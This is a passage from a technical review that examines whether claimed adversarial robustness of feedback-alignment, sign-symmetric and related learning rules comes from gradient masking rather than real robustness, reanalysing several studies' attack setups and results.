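The paper's wording shows that the attack on the FA network used the feedback-path gradient. Akrout names both sets of weights as options for the attacker, but he interprets the MNIST result as evidence that adversarial examples "generated by FA gradients" cannot fool FA networks, and he repeats in his conclusion that FA networks are robust to examples generated with FA. The 97% is therefore not comparable with the figure for the BP network, which comes from an attack of very different quality, along the true input gradient.

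He also tested each network on the images made with the other one. The table combines these transfer attacks with the direct ones.

| Network that supplied the gradient | Network under attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | BP | Accuracy falls to about 0% | Accuracy falls |
| BP | FA | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| FA | FA | Accuracy stays near 97% | Accuracy falls, but more slowly than for BP |
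| FA | BP | The images do not fool the network | Accuracy falls as $\epsilon$ grows |

The second row contradicts the claim that the FA network is actually robust. An image made with the BP network differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$ per pixel, so any such image that the FA network misclassifies is an adversarial example for the FA network. A network's robust accuracy can be no higher than its accuracy under the most successful attack within the budget, which for the FA network was the transfer attack. The white-box attack missed adversarial examples that an attacker without access to the FA network could find, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

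The last row shows that images made with FA gradients did not fool the BP network on MNIST, although that network was easy to fool. If the perturbations had been well made and the FA network had resisted them, we would expect at least some to work on the more vulnerable BP network. Their failure on both networks suggests that the perturbations were poor. Akrout listed their failure to transfer as a second advantage of FA, but on MNIST there was hardly anything to transfer, since the images did not fool the FA network either.

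In a later experiment on the same two datasets, Lin and Sengupta found that random matrices in the backward pass weakened FGSM, which supports the same conclusion.

### The pixel scale and the flat curve

At large perturbation sizes, the reported 97% accuracy should also fail the grey-image check, which caps accuracy on the MNIST test images at about 11%, the share of the most common digit. The perturbation size at which this cap applies depends on the scale of the pixel values, which Akrout does not state. His range for $\epsilon$ suggests that they ran from 0 to 1. If so, the cap applies from $\epsilon = 0.5$ upwards, and the reported accuracy there cannot be the network's robust accuracy. If the values ran from −1 to 1, another common choice, the cap applies only at $\epsilon = 1$.

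Many programs instead standardise MNIST by subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. The values then run from about −0.4 to 2.8, and an $\epsilon$ of 1 corresponds to about 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1. Reaching the grey square requires an $\epsilon$ of about 1.6, so the grey-image check cannot rule out high robust accuracy on this scale. A scale from 0 to 255 can be excluded, because an $\epsilon$ of 1 would then be a single grey level and could not have reduced the BP network's accuracy to zero.

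The transfer attack objection does not depend on the scale, because Akrout varied $\epsilon$ over the same range for direct and transferred attacks.

The scale also matters for a puzzle that the wrong direction alone may not solve. Suppose the pixels run from 0 to 1, and the software clips altered images to that range, as attack software usually does. FGSM with an $\epsilon$ of 1 then turns every pixel with a positive gradient white and every pixel with a negative gradient black, whatever its original value:

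$$\min(x_i + 1,\,1) = 1, \qquad \max(x_i - 1,\,0) = 0.$$

The only information left about the digit is whatever the signs of the gradient carry. It is hard to see how a network could classify 97% of such images correctly, even if the signs were random, and harder still to see how a second network could as well.

At least two explanations are possible. If the pixels were standardised, the perturbation would be moderate noise, which a digit classifier can often tolerate, and its wrong direction would be enough to explain the result. Alternatively, many gradient entries may have been exactly zero, as in the saturated networks that Brendel and Bethge examined, so both networks would have received largely unaltered digits. Akrout reports neither the size of the gradients nor the accuracy under random noise of the same size as the perturbation, either of which would have helped decide between these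 explanations.

### Weaker results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 the advantage shrank. The FA network lost accuracy under attacks that used its own gradients, though more slowly than the BP network, and the difference was clearest at an $\epsilon$ below 0.5. Adversarial images made with the FA network now fooled the BP network as well. Perturbations of this size may do damage simply as noise, so this result does not necessarily mean that FA gradients point in a better direction on CIFAR-10.

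The steps of 0.1 were also too coarse for this dataset. Torchattacks, a widely used library of attacks, uses a default $\epsilon$ of 8/255, or about 0.03. If Akrout's pixels ran from 0 to 1, that value lies between his first measurement, on clean images, and his second, at 0.1.

The FA network's accuracy probably declined more slowly partly because it started lower and had less to lose. Akrout does not state the clean accuracies in his text, but he and Jiménez Sanfiz later measured clean error for a modified LeNet on CIFAR-10. It was 14.2% with BP and 46.7% with FA after training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and 15.9% and 40.7% with the Adam optimiser. If the 2019 networks were similar, the FA network started 25 to 32 points below the BP network.

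Akrout's conclusion is more cautious than his opening. It limits the MNIST result to examples generated with FA, concedes that the result does not hold on CIFAR-10, and calls for more exhaustive tests on more complex data. But harder datasets would not have settled the matter without an attack on the FA network through its own forward weights, which he had available and had named as one of the two options. His transfer results establish that the FA network was vulnerable on MNIST, but not that it was as vulnerable as the BP network, so it may still have been modestly more robust.

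### Six learning rules against six attacks

The 2021 study by Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout improved on the first in several ways. They argued that a robustness test should include attacks based on different principles. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with BP, FA, DFA and the three sign-symmetric rules, using both SGD and Adam for each. Their perturbation sizes ran from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, a more sensible range for these images than the first study's. They ran four white-box attacks on the full test set, but ran two gradient-free attacks on only 500 test images because these attacks need many queries per image.

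Under the white-box attacks, the networks trained with FA and DFA lost little accuracy, while those trained with BP and the sign-symmetric rules lost much more. Among the sign-symmetric rules, frSF and brSF, which give the feedback weights random sizes, kept more accuracy than uSF, which gives them all the same size. The gradient-free attacks produced a different ranking. Few-Pixel was less effective against FA and the sign-symmetric rules than against BP, but under Square, none of the alternatives was more robust than BP. The table lists these findings with the networks' percentage errors on unaltered images.

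| Learning rule | Clean error, SGD | Clean error, Adam | White-box attacks | Few-Pixel | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 8.6 | 10.0 | Large loss | Baseline | Baseline |
| FA | 32.2 | 29.6 | Little loss | Better than BP | No gain |
| DFA | 45.9 | 32.2 | Little loss | – | No gain |
| uSF | 10.1 | 10.6 | Large loss | Better than BP | No gain |
| brSF | 11.0 | 11.1 | Less loss than uSF | Better than BP | No gain |
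| frSF | 11.2 | 11.2 | Less loss than uSF | Better than BP | No gain |

The study used four white-box attacks, FGSM, PGD, TPGD and APGD, but they provide less evidence than four independent tests would. TPGD replaces the usual loss with a measure of how far the network's output moves from its output on the clean image. APGD, here short for averaged PGD, averages several gradients at each step, which helps against networks that behave randomly. A trained ResNet-20 with fixed feedback matrices gives the same gradient each time, so averaging should change nothing. All four attacks also propagate their loss back to the pixels through the same layers, so if those layers use the wrong weights, all four get wrong gradients.

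### Which gradient the attack library received

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout do not state outright which weights their attacks used, but the design of the software leaves little doubt that it was the feedback weights. They ran the attacks with Torchattacks on networks built with their own library, BioTorch, which replaces the standard layers of PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, with its own. A PyTorch layer can define its own backward pass, and the University of Bremen's *Replace the automatic autograd with your own torch.autograd.Function* shows how for a simple linear layer. PyTorch then uses that backward pass whenever a program needs a gradient, whether for training or for an attack.

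The FGSM code in the current version of Torchattacks computes the cross-entropy loss, gets its gradient with respect to the image from PyTorch's automatic differentiation, and adds $\epsilon$ times the gradient's sign to the image. It does not check whether a layer uses substitute weights in its backward pass, so on a network with FA layers it would follow the feedback-path gradient. Getting the true input gradient would require copying the trained forward weights into an ordinary network before the attack, and Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout mention no such step. They also expected noisy gradients to weaken the attacks, which further suggests that they did not do this.

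That the attacks followed the feedback path is thus an inference from how the two libraries fit together. It is a strong one, and the order of the white-box results supports it. Take a single layer whose weights $w$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. With uSF, the cosine between the forward weights and their signs is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|w|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,w^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80,$$

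which is an angle of 37°. For frSF and brSF, the random sizes $r$ contribute another factor. If they come from a uniform distribution starting at zero, as in this study, the factor is $\mathbb{E}\,r/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,r^2} \approx 0.87$, the cosine drops to 0.69, and the angle widens to 46°. An unaligned random matrix is at about 90°. Errors from several layers can accumulate, although the shortcut connections of a ResNet carry part of the signal past the weights.

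An attack along the feedback path should therefore be strongest against BP, weaker against uSF, weaker again against frSF and brSF, and weakest against FA and DFA. The reported results for the five alternatives follow this order. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout explain part of it the same way, attributing the higher accuracy of frSF and brSF to noisier gradients. But noisier gradients make the attack worse, which is no reason to think the networks were harder to fool.

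### The accuracy trade-off as an explanation

The less accurate a network was on clean images, the better it withstood the white-box attacks. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout offered a second explanation for this overall pattern, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Earlier theoretical work had shown that on some data a classifier can become more robust only by becoming less accurate on clean images.

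Their white-box results alone cannot support this reading. Across the rules they compared, low accuracy and misleading feedback mostly go together, because poor feedback makes FA and DFA inaccurate. A real trade-off would therefore produce much the same ranking as a misdirected attack.

The Square attack uses no gradient, so it can help test whether networks trained with FA and DFA traded accuracy for robustness. If they had, they should also have withstood this attack better than networks trained with BP. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout found no such improvement, although the FA and DFA networks had clean accuracy 20 to 37 percentage points lower than the BP networks.

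This null result doesn't rule out a small advantage, because the sample had only 500 images. At that size, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the difference between two networks could be uncertain by 6 points. An advantage as large as the one the white-box curves seemed to show should still have been visible.

A trade-off also requires a gain in robustness, which low accuracy does not provide by itself. A network that misclassifies a third of its clean images can be just as easy to fool on the other two thirds. The missing comparison is with a BP network trained only to about 70% accuracy. If it lost accuracy as quickly as the fully trained one under an attack with the true gradient, low accuracy would not be the explanation.

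### The Few-Pixel result

The better results of FA and the sign-symmetric rules against Few-Pixel are harder to dismiss. This attack changes between one and five pixels of an image and can give them any colour. It finds these changes by differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them into new ones and retains those that bring the network closer to a mistake. Like Square, it uses no gradient, so misleading feedback cannot explain the better results. They are the only robustness results in the two studies that might reflect a difference in the functions the networks had learned.

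FA's lower clean accuracy complicates the comparison, because a network with an error of about 30% has fewer correctly classified images to lose, and these are probably the easier ones. The sign-symmetric networks are more informative because their clean errors were only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than those of BP networks trained with the same optimiser. That difference is unlikely to explain a clear advantage. However, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout show the size of the advantage only as curves and report no repeated training runs, and two BP networks trained from different starting weights might also differ somewhat on 500 images. They do not list DFA among the more resistant rules, so the effect does not simply grow with weight asymmetry.

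The search may also have failed more often on some networks than on others. Differential evolution tries a limited number of candidates and can miss a combination of pixels that would fool the network. The study does not give the number of candidates or show that a longer search would produce the same ranking.

Even a real advantage against Few-Pixel would not carry over to attacks that change every pixel slightly. In the linear example from the previous section, where $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the score to pixel value $i$, an attack that may change only a set $K$ of values, each by at most 1, shifts the score by at most

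$$\sum_{i\in K}|g_i|, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|g_i|$$

for a sign attack on the whole image. Five colour pixels contain 15 values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. If all the values have the same sensitivity $m$, the five pixels can shift the score by $15m$, while a sign attack with an $\epsilon$ of 8/255 shifts it by about $96m$. If most of the sensitivity sits in a few pixels, Few-Pixel becomes far more dangerous, but the sign attack does not change as long as the total stays the same. A learning rule could thus protect a network against Few-Pixel by spreading its sensitivity over the image, and leave it exactly as exposed to small changes everywhere.

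This could explain why the sign-symmetric networks did better than BP under Few-Pixel but no better under Square, though neither study measured how sensitivity was distributed over the pixels. One could test this by computing the true input gradients of the BP and sign-symmetric networks on images that both classify correctly, then comparing how much of the total sensitivity falls on the few most sensitive pixels.

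## Tests with corrected gradients, transferred attacks and gradient-free attacks

Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 study attacked an FA network through its own forward weights. Lin and Sengupta published such an attack in 2025 and later revised the paper. They trained small convolutional networks with BP, FA, DFA and a rule called local error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and DVS Gesture. DVS Gesture contains recordings of 29 people gesturing in front of an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Most of the networks were spiking, which makes the gradient correction less exact than for an ordinary network.

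### Spiking networks and the local-error rule

A spiking neuron keeps a running total of its input, the membrane potential $u$, and emits a pulse when the total exceeds a threshold $V$. At time step $t$, layer $l$ computes

$$u_l^t = \lambda u_l^{t-1} + W_l s_{l-1}^t - V s_l^{t-1}, \qquad s_l^t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_l^t > V\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because $\lambda$ is below 1, the effect of earlier input decays over time. The last term lowers the potential after each spike. A recurrent version also feeds every layer its own spikes from the previous step. Lin and Sengupta ran their networks for 3 to 30 steps per input.

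A spike has no useful derivative, so training and gradient attacks both use a surrogate gradient. They keep the spike in the forward pass and replace its derivative with the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass.

The local-error rule goes further than DFA in cutting layers off from one another. Each layer has its own loss. A fixed random matrix $G_l$ turns the layer's activity into class scores, and the layer learns to make these scores match the label. With a cross-entropy loss, this gives

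$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(G_l h_l), \qquad \delta_l^{\mathrm{LE}} = \left(G_l^{\top}(p_l - y)\right)\odot\phi'(a_l),$$

where softmax is the step that turns scores into probabilities. No error travels from one layer to another.

An attack that reuses the training signal of an FA network follows an incorrect gradient of the network's output loss. In a network trained with local errors, the signal closest to the pixels comes from the first layer's own loss, so the attacker may compute that gradient correctly and still not target the network's final output. The resulting image confuses a random readout of the first layer, but the later layers may still classify it correctly.

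### Copying the weights into a normal network

Lin and Sengupta propose a correction they call a hybrid attack. The attacker builds a second network with the same architecture and a normal backward pass, copies the target's trained weights into it, runs FGSM or PGD on the copy, and feeds the resulting images to the target.

In the white-box case, the copy and the target compute the same function, so the attack does not depend on adversarial examples transferring between them, although they describe the method as exploiting transferability. For a non-spiking network, the copy's gradient is exactly $W_1^{\top}\delta_1$, the true input gradient, and the hybrid attack is a correctly computed white-box attack. For a spiking network, the attack uses the right weights but still relies on a surrogate gradient. A network trained with BP already has a normal backward pass, so the hybrid and standard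 attacks on it are identical, and the same baseline serves for both.

The networks were also closer in clean accuracy than those in the 2021 comparison, where FA and DFA had far higher clean error than BP. Lin and Sengupta chose shallow architectures to limit this gap. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, and the spiking figures are for the non-recurrent version.

| Learning rule | MNIST, non-spiking | MNIST, spiking | CIFAR-10, non-spiking | CIFAR-10, spiking | DVS Gesture, spiking |
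|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 99.3 | 99.3 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| FA | 99.0 | 99.1 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| DFA | 98.2 | 98.3 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 87.1 |
| Local error | 98.2 | 97.9 | 64.6 | 63.2 | 86.3 |

On CIFAR-10, FA is only about three points behind BP. Local error is about ten points behind, which is enough to affect the comparison.

### How much of the advantage remains

Under the naive attack, which follows each rule's own backward path, the networks trained with FA, DFA and local errors withstood FGSM better than the BP networks on all three datasets, with the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The hybrid attack did considerably more damage to the networks trained with these three rules. It also outperformed a second naive attack, which computes its gradient from the neurons' average firing rates instead of following the spikes through time. Lin and Sengupta conclude that the apparent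 resilience of the three rules is "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation".

The word "largely" allows for a real difference. Measuring it would require subtracting the BP network's robust accuracy from that of each other network, with both attacks following the correct gradient. Lin and Sengupta plot their attack results as curves but don't give this difference as a number. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that most of the advantage disappears, but not that all of it does.

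Their measure of damage also flatters the less accurate networks. It is the relative loss of accuracy,

$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}$ is accuracy under attack. Suppose that an attack reduces both the BP network and the local-error network to 30% on CIFAR-10. From the non-spiking clean accuracies in the table, BP's relative loss is 60% and that of local error is 54%. The local-error network then looks six points more robust, although both networks classify the same number of attacked images correctly. For FA the distortion is about two points. A small remaining gap between the curves could be nothing more than this.

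The multi-step results agree with the single-step ones, and the hybrid version of PGD was again the stronger attack. But PGD took only three steps of size 0.07, which is too little movement for MNIST and too large a step for CIFAR-10. Unless the attack began at a random point, it could change an MNIST pixel by at most 0.21, which is 56% of the largest perturbation size (96/255, or about 0.38). On CIFAR-10, at an $\epsilon$ of 8/255, one step is longer than the distance between the lower and upper limits. Every step therefore moves each pixel to one of the two limits, and the attack can't make the small corrections that normally give PGD its advantage over FGSM. These settings weaken the attack on every network, including the BP ones, so they don't necessarily change the ranking of the learning rules. But the reported accuracies overstate how well all of the networks would withstand a competent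 attack.

Lin and Sengupta ran PGD only on spiking networks. They ran only single-step FGSM on their non-spiking networks, which are the only ones for which the hybrid attack uses the exact gradient. The hybrid attack was again stronger than the naive one. The study lacks the cleanest test, which would be a many-step attack using the true input gradient on a non-spiking FA or DFA network.

In their black-box test, the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its weights. The attacker computed adversarial examples in both ways on a surrogate network with the same architecture and the same kind of error path. The hybrid method's examples were again more effective. Akrout's FA images, which failed to fool a BP network on MNIST, might therefore have transferred better if he had computed the gradient with the forward weights.

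The same caution applies to Lin and Sengupta's comparison between spiking and ordinary networks. The ordinary networks were more vulnerable to the hybrid attack. Lin and Sengupta attribute the spiking networks' resilience to the way spikes turn continuous values into discrete ones, which may absorb small perturbations. That is plausible, but the attack uses a surrogate gradient for spiking networks and the exact gradient for ordinary ones, so part of the difference could be another artifact of the kind the study set out to remove. A similar doubt applies to the finding that recurrent spiking networks were generally more resilient than non-recurrent ones, except with FA on CIFAR-10. Lin and Sengupta suspect that architecture or training settings caused the exception, but they do not confirm it. A gradient-free attack could help settle both questions, but they did not run one.

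Adversarial training defends a network by training it on adversarial examples as well as clean images. If the examples are generated through a feedback path with random matrices, the network trains against weak attacks and may remain vulnerable to strong ones. In Goodfellow's early experiment with random signs, training on noisy digits barely reduced the error under FGSM, which suggests that training on weak attacks could provide little protection.

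### Sign-symmetric fine-tuning

Sign-symmetric feedback should distort an attack's gradients much less than random feedback does, because the angle between a single layer's forward and feedback weights is only about 37° with uSF and 46° with frSF or brSF. But Berriche and colleagues found an advantage over BP of up to 71.88 percentage points under gradient attacks.

The networks started as versions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 that BP had already trained on ImageNet. Each was given a new output layer, and all the weights were then trained for another 10 or 20 passes through the data, with either BP or one of the three sign-symmetric rules. This design is attractive because BP handles the difficult task of learning useful features, and the alternative rule only has to adapt them. It also largely avoids the low clean accuracy that makes FA hard to assess.

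Under FGSM and five-step PGD, the BP-tuned ResNet-18 fell to zero accuracy by $\epsilon = 0.1$, while the sign-symmetric versions lost accuracy gradually. The rules with random magnitudes, frSF and brSF, did best.

Depth can explain how small angles produce a large advantage. If the weights behave like independent Gaussian numbers, the cosine between the true gradient and the feedback-path gradient is roughly the product of the cosines of all the layers that the error passes through. For AlexNet's eight layers of weights, this product is about 0.17 for uSF and 0.05 for frSF and brSF. For VGG-16's sixteen layers, the values are about 0.03 and 0.003. In the linear example, the cosine is also the fraction of its full strength that an attack keeps, so an attack on these networks could be very weak even though each layer's feedback is fairly accurate. These figures are only rough, since trained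 weights are not independent Gaussian numbers, but frSF and brSF did appear more robust than uSF, as the calculation predicts.

Berriche and colleagues give essentially the same explanation. They write that the fine-tuned networks are robust because the approximate gradient "obfuscates the use of exact gradients" by an attack, and they present this as a benefit of the learning rule. This explanation makes sense only if their attacks computed gradients through the feedback path. They also acknowledge that most attacks target networks trained with BP, and call for new ones tailored to biologically plausible rules. A white-box attacker does not need a new method, because the hybrid attack would work on all three of their architectures without modification.

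An even simpler control would need no new training. One could take a network fine-tuned with BP, replace the transposed weights in its backward pass with their signs, and run FGSM again. The network's prediction for any given input would not change, so any gain in accuracy under attack would have to come from the change to the attack. If the gain were as large as the one Berriche and colleagues report, the change to the attack would be enough to explain their result, without any effect of the learning rule. Lin and Sengupta used the same idea in their layer-by-layer test with random matrices.

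Berriche and colleagues' image retrieval experiments also suggest that the attacks were too weak. The network converts each image into a 32-bit code, and a search returns the database images whose codes are closest to the query's. The score, mean average precision, is high when the first results show the same kind of object as the query. The attacks alter the query. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, VGG-16 scored about 12% after fine-tuning with BP and about 40% after fine-tuning with sign-symmetric feedback.

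The grey-image check applies to these scores too. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, identical grey queries would all return the same list, which can be right for only a few of the 100 classes, so the average score should fall to a few percent. Neither 12% nor 40% therefore measures the network's real robustness. On CIFAR-10, the BP version of VGG-16 lost only 28.65% at this $\epsilon$ from a clean score of 85.2%, so the five-step attacks could be much weaker than the strongest possible attack even when the gradient was correct.

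### Gradient-free attacks on 32 images

Berriche and colleagues also ran two gradient-free attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump. The advantage disappeared under these attacks, and no learning rule was consistently more robust than the others. The Square attack gave similar results in 2021.

They regard this as expected, because these attacks do not depend on the learning algorithm. But the attacks do depend on the function the algorithm produced. If sign-symmetric fine-tuning had moved the decision boundaries further from the images, Boundary and HopSkipJump would have needed larger perturbations, and the network would have classified more images correctly at a given perturbation budget. The null result is therefore evidence against the paper's broader conclusion that sign-symmetric rules are robust fine-tuners.

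How strong that evidence is depends on how many images were attacked. The text gives 5,000 per dataset, but the accuracy tables suggest fewer. Almost every entry is a multiple of 1/32, apart from rounding; for example, 90.62% is 29/32 and 53.12% is 17/32. The headline advantage of 71.88 points is also a multiple, 23/32. This pattern would not arise by chance with 5,000 images. The training batch size was 32, so the tables most likely report results for a single batch.

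The clean accuracies are also unusually high. ResNet-18 scores 87.5% on ImageNet after fine-tuning with BP, although the standard version reaches about 70%. A network with 70% accuracy would score that high on about one in fifty random batches of 32 images. AlexNet also scores 87.5%, compared with its usual accuracy of about 57%, which is much harder to explain by chance. The batch may have come from the training images or from an easier subset.

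On MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, some networks were more accurate under attack than without it. ResNet-18 fine-tuned with BP classified 53.1% of clean images correctly, but 68.7% under the Boundary attack and 59.3% under HopSkipJump. A correctly scored attack cannot raise accuracy, because it succeeds with zero perturbation on any image the network already misclassifies. The clean and attacked figures probably come from different images, or the scoring counted some failures of the attack software as correct answers. Berriche and colleagues do not comment on the increase.

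They also don't give a perturbation limit for these two attacks. With enough queries and no limit, both attacks should nearly always find an adversarial example, so accuracy under them is meaningful only for a given maximum perturbation size. A different limit could have produced quite different accuracies in the tables.

With 32 images, each image accounts for 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. The difference between two networks has a margin of error of about ±24 points when both accuracies are near 50%, and about ±15 points when both are near 10%. No single entry in the tables can therefore rule out a moderate advantage for sign-symmetric feedback.

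The table below converts the published percentages back into counts and pools them across the three architectures, which makes the result more informative. It keeps MS COCO separate because of the impossible increases.

| Fine-tuning rule | Boundary: CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | HopSkipJump: CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Boundary: MS COCO | HopSkipJump: MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 9.4% | 9.4% | 63.5% | 65.6% |
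| uSF | 8.9% | 10.4% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| frSF | 10.4% | 11.5% | 65.6% | 52.1% |
| brSF | 15.1% | 9.9% | 51.0% | 42.7% |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet columns each combine 192 image tests per rule, which reduces the margin of error for a difference to about 6 points. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, since the three architectures may have been tested on the same images. The largest advantage over BP, 5.7 points for brSF under the Boundary attack, is within the margin, and most of it comes from AlexNet on ImageNet. brSF is level with BP under HopSkipJump.

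The pooled figures are consistent with a real advantage of a few points, perhaps as many as ten or twelve for brSF, but are hard to reconcile with one close to 72 points. The white-box advantage was so large that even a poor gradient-free test can show that most of it came from the attack. The same test is far too imprecise to show that sign-symmetric fine-tuning has no effect on robustness.

### Examples transferred from another network

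A transfer attack also avoids a misleading feedback path. Two 2026 studies of learners outside the feedback alignment family illustrate how differently its successes and failures should count as evidence.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) tested image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good answers. The classifiers resisted direct gradient attacks, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.29%, below chance, when the attacker used adversarial examples computed on an ordinarily trained network. Examples computed on the reinforcement-learning networks were much less harmful, leaving every network tested against them with accuracy above 40%. Akrout's transfer results on MNIST show the same asymmetry, which in both studies suggests that the direct attack missed adversarial examples.

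The opposite pattern appears in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026). Fuzzy ARTMAP sorts inputs into categories that compete until one wins. A white-box attack designed around this competition succeeded, even though the competition is not smooth and might be expected to hinder gradient attacks. On all four datasets, the attack was stronger than examples transferred from another model, so testing with the transfer attack alone would have considerably overstated Fuzzy ARTMAP's robustness.

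This matters for the most favourable transfer result for a biologically plausible rule, which comes from Zee, Mali and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Backpropagation-Free Framework for Images*. Their rule, error-kernel driven activation alignment (EKDAA), is designed for convolutional networks. Every forward filter has a separate error kernel, which carries error signals to the layer below. The signals define a target activity for that layer,

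$$\text{target} = \phi\left(a - \beta d\right),$$

where $a$ is the layer's input before the nonlinear function, $d$ the error arriving from above and $\beta$ a constant. The filters then change so as to bring the actual activity closer to the target. The error kernels are not fixed, as they would be in FA, but learn alongside the filters.

Zee and colleagues attacked the trained networks with adversarial examples made on a separate four-layer convolutional network. They used FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation just large enough to cause a mistake. They tested 1,000 images each from Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent, including the clean accuracies from their main experiments.

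| Attack | Learning rule | Fashion MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BP | 90.0 | 88.5 | 71.1 |
| None | EKDAA | 90.0 | 82.3 | 63.4 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | BP | 24.7 | 14.2 | 40.5 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | EKDAA | 49.8 | 18.7 | 44.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | BP | 40.2 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | EKDAA | 83.9 | 19.0 | 13.0 |

EKDAA is more accurate than BP under attack in all six comparisons. On Fashion MNIST, where their clean accuracy is identical, EKDAA leads by 25 points under FGSM and 44 under Carlini–Wagner, differences too large for sampling error to explain. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it leads by at most 4.5 points, and only the FGSM result on SVHN clearly exceeds the margin of error for 1,000 images. EKDAA's clean accuracy is lower than BP's on these two datasets, so its advantage is larger when measured by how far accuracy falls under attack. On CIFAR-10,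 FGSM lowered EKDAA's accuracy by 19 points and BP's by 31.

Misleading feedback cannot be the cause, because the attack did not use EKDAA's error kernels. But the adversarial examples were made for another network, and they fool a target only to the extent that it makes similar mistakes. If Zee and colleagues trained the substitute network with BP, as seems likely, it probably resembled the BP target more closely than the EKDAA one. The type of unit may have added to the difference. EKDAA worked best with tanh units, which level off for large positive and negative inputs, whereas FA and DFA worked better with ReLU units in the same study. If the substitute and the BP target both used ReLU units, that would be another reason for the examples to transfer better to BP.

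The Carlini–Wagner result is particularly sensitive to such differences. The attack stops close to the decision boundary of the network it was computed for, so the image can still fall on the correct side of a slightly different boundary in the target network. This could be why the attack, which is usually stronger than FGSM, lowered EKDAA's accuracy on Fashion MNIST by only 6 points.

Computing the adversarial examples on an EKDAA network instead of a BP network would test this explanation. If these examples fooled other EKDAA networks more easily than they fooled BP networks, the advantage in the table would largely reflect similarity between the substitute and the target. A white-box attack through the forward filters would be a more direct test, and it is possible because tanh units are differentiable.

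## Direct feedback alignment combined with a hidden optical layer

An attacker can get around a misleading feedback path by computing the gradient with the forward weights. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), at the French company LightOn, tested a network where an attacker could not do this, because even the people who trained it did not know all of its forward weights. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, they placed an optical device inside a VGG-16 classifier and trained the layers below it with a DFA signal. Any robustness could come from the secret optical component, the learning rule or both, so they ran an ablation study to separate their effects.

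### A layer with unknown weights

A VGG-16 for small images ends in three fully connected layers. Cappelli and colleagues replaced the middle one with LightOn's optical processing unit (OPU). The signal $a$ from the layer below first becomes a vector of bits $b$, one per unit, depending on the sign of each entry. The OPU sends light patterned with these bits through a material that scatters it, and a camera records the brightness at many points. The result is

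$$m = |Ub|^2,$$

where $U$ is a large matrix of random complex numbers and the square applies to each entry separately. The scattering material fixes $U$, so its values are not stored in any file that an intruder could copy.

The layers above the device learn by ordinary BP. Gradients cannot pass through the device, so the output error skips it and reaches the layer below through a fixed random matrix $B$, as in DFA. Because DFA trains convolutional layers badly, the error then passes down through them by ordinary BP, using their own transposed weights. Random feedback therefore enters the network at a single point.

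The hidden matrix $U$ poses a different problem for an attacker than the feedback matrices of FA and DFA, because the trained network needs $U$, but not $B$, to classify images. An attacker who lacks $U$ therefore lacks part of the function to be attacked. Copying the known weights into a normal network, as in Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack, would still leave out the $U$ layer. Under the rule that Carlini and colleagues adopted from cryptography, keeping $U$ secret is a legitimate defence if the secret is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Replacing $U$ is fairly easy, since changing the wavelength of the light produces a new random matrix and only the classifier on top then needs fine-tuning. It is much less certain that $U$ is impossible to extract.

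### Gradient attacks without the matrix

Cappelli and colleagues attacked the network with 50 steps of PGD and tried two substitutes for the missing gradient. The first was the training signal, which reaches the layer below the device through $B$ and continues to the pixels through the correct weights. For the second, they followed the standard remedy for shattered gradients, replacing the sign function with a smooth function (tanh) in the backward pass and $U$ with a second random matrix.

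On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network with the OPU kept 20 to 40 percentage points more accuracy than an ordinary VGG-16 attacked with its true input gradient. At the largest perturbation sizes, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero, while the defended network's stayed above chance. The defence barely reduced clean accuracy, so a low starting point does not explain the difference. The second substitute worked no better than the first.

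This failure shows only that guessing $U$ does not help the attacker. Cappelli and colleagues took it as evidence that the attacker cannot build a reliable approximation of the hidden layer, but a second random matrix drawn from the same distribution is otherwise unrelated to $U$ and does not approximate it. A serious attempt to approximate the layer would estimate $U$ from measurements or train a differentiable copy of the layer.

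The attack that used the training signal did some damage, probably because it used the exact weights between the pixels and the layer below the device. This let it change that layer's activity efficiently, even if often in the wrong direction. In a network trained entirely with FA, the last step back to the pixels also uses random weights.

### Gradient-free attacks and the ablation

A secret matrix should not hinder an attack that only queries the network's outputs. Cappelli and colleagues ran three such attacks on images that the network classified correctly, with a limit of 15,000 queries per image and an $\epsilon$ of 8/256. They used a simulated OPU for convenience.

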